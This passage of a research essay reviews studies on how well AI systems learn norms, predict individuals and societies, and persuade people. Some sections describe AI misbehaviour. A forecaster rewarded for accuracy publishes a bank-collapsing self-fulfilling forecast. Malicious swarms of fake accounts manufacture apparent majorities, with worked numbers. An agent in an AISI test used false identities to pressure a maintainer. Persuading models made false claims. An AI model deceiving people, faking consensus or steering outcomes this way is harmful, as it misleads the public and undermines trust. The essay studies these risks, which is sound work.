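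Current AI systems fall short of normative competence. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model hard exam questions and let it consult two other models, which shared their reasoning if it followed a hidden rule and otherwise answered "No response." The 48 rules were deliberately silly so that no model could have learned them in training. One required the word "brimble" instead of "because". With only a memory of the last ten debates, the small model mostly failed to learn the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent.

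Extra software that looked for the rule and edited the newcomer's answers helped, sometimes a great deal. But when the other models also had personal habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when copying takes more effort, but the models kept copying. When the strongest model ran the extra software, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

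The newcomer was a very small model, so its failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Wynn and colleagues warn that a model that did learn a group's unspoken rules might use them to deceive or manipulate its members.

### Experiments in agreement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and collective decisions. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

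The 5,734 participants across the studies preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. However, the preference was modest, the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and the statements were not binding on anyone.

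A 2025 trial in Kentucky was closer to real politics. Officials asked residents of the Bowling Green area how it should develop over the next 25 years, and used AI to sort and summarise the replies. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on one another's suggestions. Many suggestions won wide agreement, including a call for more medical specialists nearby. But the participants chose to take part, so they may not represent all residents, and they would probably find it harder to agree on whose taxes should pay for the extra doctors.

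Edelman and colleagues describe a study on a harder subject, in which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. When a language model interviewed them, people moved from slogans to describing what they would pay attention to. Someone who at first wanted to tell her not to have an abortion because of the Bible might end up wanting her to talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in which situations, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". Afterwards, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

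That figure is impressive for such a question, but the method starts from a definition of values that excludes ideological statements and anything that is only a means to something else. A Catholic might object that her belief about abortion is one of her deepest values, and that the interview turned it into a preference for good mentoring. Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, so independent researchers should repeat the trial. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) would let individuals and communities choose the goals that an AI system helps them pursue. That works better for a personal assistant than for a law, which has to apply to people who chose differently.

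### Rules that people did not make

Edelman and colleagues fear that a company could use AI to get permits for a project that displaces thousands of people before those people could respond. They propose that AI delegates negotiate for citizens at the same speed, using a record of the citizens' values and explaining each decision. Such a delegate might predict its constituents' wishes better than any politician, but a correct prediction would not give them a say in a law or a chance to vote against the politicians who passed it. People often accept laws they dislike because they have both.

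*AI and Democratic Publics* warns that research on improving democracy with AI often rests on unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Elections give losers a reason to accept defeat and let voters remove people who abuse their power, and research can overlook these functions if it assumes that democracy's main task is to combine opinions accurately. In ICML's *Alignment is social*, Hadfield proposes that human juries oversee the behaviour of AI models. This would preserve more of these functions, but juries are slow, and AI delegates are attractive mainly because they are fast.

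Small trials can show that AI helps people agree on wording, but a constitution also has to bind powerful people who would prefer a different one. In 2011 a council of 25 Icelanders drafted a new constitution and took suggestions from the public online. About two-thirds of voters backed the draft in an advisory referendum the following year, but parliament never adopted it.

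## How well AI systems can predict people and societies

Optimists and pessimists about AI both tend to assume that it will predict people well, whether to bargain for them or to exploit them. AI systems now predict average opinions very well but individual people only moderately well. They have also become good at forecasting the results of experiments, in which researchers change one thing for a limited group. Nobody has shown that AI systems can forecast how a whole society would respond to what the systems themselves do, and a superintelligence would still face part of that difficulty.

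### What most people think

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and belching, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 items. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of 50 items on a scale from 0 to 9, and each item received about 40 ratings. The researchers later asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, to estimate the average rating for each item.

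GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They missed the average by 0.68 points, a smaller error than any of the 555 people made. Some of this advantage came from the model's use of decimals, since people could answer only in whole numbers. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people when the researchers rounded its estimates. Three other models did nearly as well.

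| Model | Average miss | People beaten | People beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

However, the models' task was to estimate the average rating, while each person gave their own. Suppose half the raters give an item 3 and the other half give it 7. The average is 5, so every rater misses it by 2. A model that answers 5 is exactly right, even though nobody holds that opinion and the model may have no information about why people disagree.

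Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate an act's appropriateness are mostly reporting what they believe the shared standard is. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which people follow norms because of what they expect others to think. But personal taste surely affects the ratings too. A fairer test would ask people to predict the average rating as well, which Strimling and colleagues recommend for future research.

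GPT-4.5 came roughly as close to the full average rating as the average of six or seven randomly chosen people would. This estimate is based on the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 2 points on a typical item, and on the fact that averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their differences. An advantage of this size is valuable to a newcomer who has nobody to ask, but most people can learn what is rude by asking several others.

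The models also shared some mistakes. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people had hymns and prayers in mind, while the models' ratings reflected someone absorbed in a book. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, although GPT-5 rated it too high. Across all the items, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Checking one model's judgment against another's would therefore miss some of the mistakes.

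Averages for a whole country can hide differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model small enough to run on a laptop. On opinion surveys, the model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, scored 80.9 per cent, and a statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8 per cent.

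The small model had been trained on the same families of surveys, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate on new questions. Much of the small model's accuracy came from predicting the national answer. On unseen questions from survey families in its training data, its error was only 19 per cent lower than that from giving every group the national figure. Still, a political party or a fraudster could afford to run such a model.

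### What one person will do

An AI needs to know more than how people behave on average to bargain for someone or deceive her. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 individual American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a person's record and answers further questions as if it were that person. The table shows how often the simulations matched the participants' own answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

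| Basis for the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People changed about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks, so no simulation could be expected to match them every time. The best simulation in the table, which used the interview and surveys, was 92 per cent as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. Giving everyone the most common answer would be 75 per cent as accurate, so the simulation closed two-thirds of the gap between that method and people's own consistency.

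In the interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining text averaged about 1,300 words, and many people have written far more to a chatbot.

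The interview and surveys did not help the simulations predict how people played the games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and tests of trust and generosity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations had an error of 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. The simulations also came closer than people did to maximising their own earnings.

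This failure matters because such games measure whether people will follow norms of fairness and reciprocity at their own expense. People's choices two weeks later were highly correlated with their first ones (r = 0.90), so random choice does not explain the failure. People evidently had stable habits that their interviews did not reveal to the model.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, were less impressed with simulations of particular people, or "digital twins". They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the people with their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 100 per cent minus the average error, expressed as a percentage of the response scale. The twins scored 74.8 per cent, hardly better than simulations given only a person's demographic details (74.6) or no information about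 the person (73.4). Random answers scored 62.9.

The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They showed more trust in technology than people's answers did, and were more often correct on factual questions.

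The two studies' results probably differ partly because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard survey, using other survey answers and a broad life interview. Peng and colleagues often asked about unfamiliar situations, for which even 500 answers might be little help. They also tried better models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the twins' performance remained modest at best.

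Park and colleagues made progress on one of Peng's complaints, that twins resemble the underlying model more than the person. Their best simulation gave the same answer as the person on 73 per cent of survey questions, and the same answer as a generic simulation on 64 per cent. But a simulation can have a low average error without capturing what distinguishes one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models mostly reproduced typical scores on personality questionnaires, and that even the best exception, GPT-4, had clear limits.

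Even weak predictions could be useful to someone who deals with many people. The fee collector in the marketplace game wants to pay 22 of the 450 traders at A to leave. Suppose the traders' asking prices follow a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $30, and she approaches the 22 who a model predicts will ask for the least.

| Correlation between predicted and real prices | Average price of the 22 |
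|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 0.2 | $88 |
| 0.5 | $69 |
| 1 | $38 |

A correlation of 0.2, like that of Peng's twins, saves her 12 per cent. That saving would be useful to a company with ten million customers. But a plotter who needs one particular general to stay in his barracks would gain little, because the prediction leaves out most of what will decide the general's behaviour.

Another method is to train a model on what people do in experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur this way, by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a publicly available language model, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 paper that introduced Centaur, argues that understanding the mind requires a single model of many tasks.

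In the two-step task, some people plan ahead, others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and many do both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical assessment, notes that Centaur reproduced this range of strategies. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. It proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not they came from a mind. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, perhaps because Centaur's base model was weaker or because the questions were unlike its training data.

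A model that predicts behavior without explaining it is more useful for some purposes than for others. A shop can use one to choose the discount that will sell more shoes, as long as people keep behaving as they did in the data. An AI system that planned to replace a country's currency would have very little data on similar events, so it would need some understanding of why people accept money.

### The results of experiments

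An AI system that can predict how people will respond to a message or a payment can compare many versions before trying any of them. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4's ability to predict responses using 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample's answers under each condition, then estimated the effects by comparing those answers across conditions.

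The estimates were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. They remained accurate for experiments whose results were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply remembering them. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. Predictions were less accurate for 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once, but expert forecasters found those harder too.

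GPT-4 was better at ranking treatments than at estimating the size of their effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were about twice the actual effects, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. He warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages might still help someone choose the most harmful from a list.

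Simulated people can seem realistic and still respond wrongly to a treatment. Suppose real people rate a policy at 50 on average, and at 53 after reading an argument for it, so the argument has an effect of 3. One simulation gives 40 and 43, which are both wrong by 10, but it gets the effect right. Another gives 49 and 56, which are much closer to the real ratings, but it puts the effect at 7.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes. The simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as those from two simple statistical models fitted to the data. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the error of the statistical models.

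Choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers often made the predicted effects less accurate. It raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting effects on climate-friendly action from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. Simulated people's actions also matched their beliefs more closely than real people's did, with a correlation of 0.39 for one model compared with 0.11 among the real participants. Someone relying on such a simulation might change people's beliefs and then find that they acted much as before.

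These were cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. Training models on individual responses from past experiments can also improve their predictions, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. But experiments about norms may be particularly hard to predict. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 experiments carried out in everyday settings, with lower accuracy on those about social norms, ethnicity and ethical dilemmas.

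The most recent results are better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had published before their studies and asked for forecasts of the results. She tested each model only on studies whose results appeared after its training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The test had 1,459 usable questions from 36 papers.

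OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was eligible for 862 of these questions, from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. When Astra forecast a larger effect, the real effect was usually larger too, by about 86 per cent of the forecast difference, so Astra exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. The comparison between the models is imperfect, because Vivalt used different experiments and asked for forecasts directly instead of simulating participants.

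The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For each effect, they gave a range meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and it did about that often. The ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Still, a few papers accounted for much of the total error. A researcher can tolerate an occasional large error, but one could ruin a secret attempt to take control of a bank.

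An experiment also leaves most of society unchanged. If 500 unemployed people receive job training, some will get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. If everyone receives it, that advantage largely disappears, and the effect depends on whether employers create more jobs. A model that forecasts the trial perfectly could therefore still be badly wrong about a national programme.

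### Elections, wars and other events

Forecasting tournaments test predictions about the wider world. Forecasters give probabilities for events such as an election result or a ceasefire, and organisers often grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and squaring the difference makes confident mistakes count heavily. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

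Vivalt, citing the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), says AI has been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, still ranked above the best language models on the institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench. Superforecasters are much more accurate than the general public, so it matters which humans an AI system beats. But the models have clearly improved fast, and a superintelligent AI would presumably forecast such events better than any human.

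Even an excellent forecaster may have to give the leading candidate in a close election only a 60 per cent chance of winning. Uncertainty compounds when a plan has several steps. If each of five steps has a 70 per cent chance of success, and the results are independent, the whole plan has a 17 per cent chance of working. If better foresight raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the plan's chance rises to 59 per cent. That is a large gain, but the plan would still fail about two times in five.

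Tournament questions are also mostly about events that the forecasters can hardly influence. Forecasters rarely have to predict what a government would do if it found out that they were trying to overthrow it.

### What a family's records did not reveal

Some outcomes may be hard to predict even with a great deal of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine.

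The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four inputs. GPT-4.5's estimates of average ratings had an R² of 0.89. The tasks are very different, but much of the gap is to be expected because individual accidents and quirks tend to cancel out in an average. For example, an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

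The Challenge took place before large language models, so its results do not show how well today's AI would do. But many teams using different methods all did about equally badly, which suggests that the surveys lacked the information needed for good predictions. A child's grades might depend on a new friend or an illness that no interviewer had asked about. A superintelligence with the same files would lack the same information. It might do much better if it could also read the family's messages and bank statements, but some of the causes, such as a car accident when the child was 14, had not yet happened when the surveys were done.

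### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even with better records, publishing a forecast can change the behavior it predicts, a problem known as reflexivity. Suppose a well-known AI system publishes a forecast that a share *p* of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money. If a tenth of depositors would withdraw anyway and the forecast frightens a further share of 0.6*p* into doing so, the total share who withdraw is 0.1 + 0.6*p*.

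| Published forecast | Actual withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 58% |

If the published forecast is that a share *p* of people will leave, the share who actually leave is 0.1 + 0.6*p*. Only a forecast of 25 per cent comes true, because that is the fixed point, where *p* = 0.1 + 0.6*p*. Without any forecast, 10 per cent would have left, but publishing a forecast of 10 per cent would raise the share to 16 per cent.

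Correct public forecasts are therefore possible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecaster may find such a forecast by trial and error. For example, she might forecast that 10 per cent of a bank's depositors will withdraw, and see 16 per cent do so. If she then forecasts 16 per cent at a similar bank, and keeps using each result as the next forecast, her next two forecasts will be 19.6 and 21.8 per cent. Each forecast is 40 per cent closer than the last to 25 per cent, the forecast that would come true.

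Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) generalised this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model stable if, once a forecaster publishes or uses it, no other model would fit people's resulting behaviour better. The forecaster then has no reason to change it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the bank example, retraining leads to a stable model because each extra percentage point in the forecast adds only 0.6 points of withdrawals.

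Depositors may react more sharply than that once they start to fear a run. Suppose 5 per cent withdraw their money when the forecast is 20 per cent or lower. Each additional point in the forecast makes another 2 per cent of depositors withdraw, up to a maximum of 85 per cent when the forecast is 60 per cent or higher.

| Published forecast | Actual withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 25% |
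| 35% | 35% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 85% | 85% |

Three forecasts now come true. The middle one, 35 per cent, is unstable because a slightly higher or lower forecast moves withdrawals further in the same direction. But the forecaster can publish 5 per cent and the bank will survive, or 85 per cent and it will probably collapse, and her record will be perfect either way. The marketplace game has the same structure.

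A forecaster who had bet against the bank would have an obvious reason to publish 85 per cent, but a reward for accuracy alone could also push an AI system towards a harmful forecast. Suppose that a forecast that 40 per cent of depositors will leave would come true if published, and so would a forecast of 99 per cent. Suppose also that training scores the system on each depositor separately. If the system publishes 40 per cent, it can't tell which depositors will leave, so its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24. If it publishes 99 per cent, almost everybody leaves and its score is about 0.01. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest error on the behaviour it causes, so the optimal forecast here is the one that destroys the bank.

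To choose an outcome in this way, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, and a small mistake about their reactions can put her forecast far from the right one. In the first bank example, she might think that each extra point in her forecast adds 0.6 points of withdrawals when it really adds 0.8. The forecast that comes true would then be 50 per cent, not 25. If she publishes 25, then 30 per cent of the depositors withdraw.

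The owner of a large online platform can measure how people react to adverts and headlines, which they see every day, by showing different versions to different users. This method works much less well for bank runs and coups, because they are rare and each one changes how people respond to the next. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, which gave regulators and depositors elsewhere reason to react differently to similar news.

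People can also change their behaviour to influence a prediction. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people classified by an algorithm may alter the features it uses, and its operators may then have to retrain it. If depositors suspected that a forecaster was causing bank runs, they might ignore her or demand an investigation. Jedlička's hope that fear of an AI takeover will prevent one also depends on people changing their behaviour in response to a prediction.

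Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, expect AI to make cultural change even harder to forecast. They propose an uncertainty principle, by analogy with Heisenberg's in physics: the more precisely AI models measure a culture's current state, the less reliably they can forecast how it will change, because people use the same technology to build systems that act within the culture and change it.

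The principle is a useful warning, but it is not a law like Heisenberg's. Guilbeault and colleagues themselves cite a study in which a language model trained on older text forecast the arguments that political partisans would make in later crises. AI could also make people easier to predict if they all relied on it for advice. If most depositors asked the same AI system whether their money was safe, their response would depend mainly on what the system told them, so its owner would have little need to forecast that response.

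## Whether prediction gives the power to change minds and norms

An AI system that predicts people well could use its predictions to try to change what individuals think, for example by arguing with them. It could also use them to change what people believe about one another. That might be enough to change a norm, since on Bicchieri's account people follow norms largely because of what they expect others to do and approve of. AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing opinions in text conversations, although information about the other person seems to help them very little. There is less evidence on false beliefs about other people, but prediction may matter more in that case.

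### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. British adults rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, without being told whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them in the same experiment.

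| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

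Earlier evidence was less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or humans were more persuasive overall.

The AI systems won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

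### Whether knowing the person helps

If AI persuades people by understanding them individually, information about them should make it much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments also varied the models' size, training and instructions.

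| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

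The information about each person always included their initial rating and their written reasons for it, and some versions added nine facts such as age, gender and party. Using this information never raised persuasion by more than one point. This counts against the idea that AI is persuasive because it models each individual better.

It doesn't rule the idea out, because even a model without this information could read what the person wrote during the conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and some of that gain may have come from answering each person's objections. A model would also learn far more from a two-hour interview like the one Park and colleagues used than from nine facts. But Park's interviews improved predictions of survey answers only moderately, so they seem unlikely to transform persuasion.

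Other studies conflict on whether personal information makes persuasion more effective. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues (2025), is often cited as evidence that it does. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that, in that study, GPT-4 with personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it cannot show how much the information contributed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations did better than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a persuader that misjudges its target may do better with a generic appeal.

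Prediction did help when it was used to choose between replies. The second model in the table had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, it compared at least 12 possible replies and chose the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Predicting how people generally respond therefore increased persuasion more than using information about one person did, which fits the finding that AI predicts averages much better than individuals.

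The same methods made the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, down from 78 per cent. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since instructing a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

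These results give little evidence that AI's persuasiveness will grow as fast as its other abilities. Among models trained by the large AI companies, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. The much stronger models in the 2026 experiments moved people by about 13 points, not far above the 11.8 points of the newer GPT-4o, although the designs differ too much for an exact comparison. A superintelligent AI might find methods of persuasion that nobody has thought of. These experiments would not have detected such methods, because people devised the strategies that the models followed.

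### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion matters little to an institution if people go on behaving as before. So Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years raised it by about 7 pence, but they had to type to strangers and might have done better face to face.

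*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. For example, instructions to argue with facts were among the most effective at changing opinions and among the least effective at gaining signatures.

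Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who wanted to shift a norm might care more about the signatures, because other people can see a list of supporters but not a private change of mind. Getting existing supporters to act can therefore change what everyone else expects.

### How long the effects last

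In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than the control group when they received a new £1 about four and a half months later.

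A persuader could get around this by acting just before a vote or by coming back every few weeks. An AI system could easily hold repeated conversations, but nobody yet knows whether their effects add up or whether people stop listening.

### People who can walk away

Nearly all of these participants were paid to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people through adverts on Meta's platforms. Even with an offer of $1 for talking to a chatbot, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert wrote two or more messages. They estimated that showing the advert to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it.

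Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in their experiments, but that a video advert would work only 1 per cent as well. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, video adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

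The chatbots in that study were also no more persuasive than the videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign adverts, but their arguments can't affect people who never start a conversation with them.

The company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, since hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots every week. Someone who joins existing conversations has one too. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They reported in a draft paper that these replies succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. After Reddit and the forum's users objected to the secrecy, the researchers did not publish the paper. The forum's users are unusually open to argument,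 but they read the replies without being paid to.

### How to manufacture a consensus

An AI system might not need to win arguments if it could make people think everyone else had already changed their minds. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how groups of AI agents, or swarms, could do this. Each agent would keep a lasting identity and memory. The agents would pursue a shared goal in different tones, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted similar text at similar times, which a swarm could avoid.

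A small swarm of fake accounts could make a minority view look like the majority view, because most people read more than they write. Suppose an online group has 10,000 members, of whom 30 per cent want to abandon some local custom, and 100 members post about it, 30 in favour and 70 against. Forty fake accounts in favour would make opinion look evenly divided, and 110 would create an apparent two-thirds majority. If 20 of the genuine opponents then stopped posting because they thought they were losing, 40 fake accounts would be enough to create an apparent majority of 58 per cent, even though none of the 10,000 members had changed their private opinion.

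This is the false count from the marketplace game, and the kind of prediction AI is good at would help produce it. A convincing fake member has to sound like a typical one, which requires knowing what the group finds normal, funny or rude. A swarm could also test many messages at once and repeat whichever drew the best response. It would have the most influence on a group that was already close to changing, since experiments suggest that a committed minority can sometimes change a group's convention.

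Fake accounts have less influence over customs that people can observe for themselves. Someone who sees her neighbours queue every morning will not easily believe that queueing has gone out of fashion. Beliefs about whether others trust an election result are easier to manipulate, because few people can check them against daily life. People are also harder to mislead when they can inspect something besides other people's opinions. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused (AISI, *Incident Report*, August 2026). A maintainer can examine the code itself, but people have no such independent evidence of what their neighbours approve of.

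### Whether false beliefs about others change behaviour

Field experiments show that people often misjudge what their neighbours think, and that correcting the mistake can change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) asked about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Almost nine in ten privately agreed, but most underestimated how many of the others did. The researchers told the true figure to a randomly chosen half of the men, and 32 per cent of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Several months later, the wives of the men who were told the figure were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

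Nobody had argued with these men about whether women should work. But the information was true, and it let most of them do what they already thought acceptable. A swarm trying to make people act against their own opinions would have a harder task.

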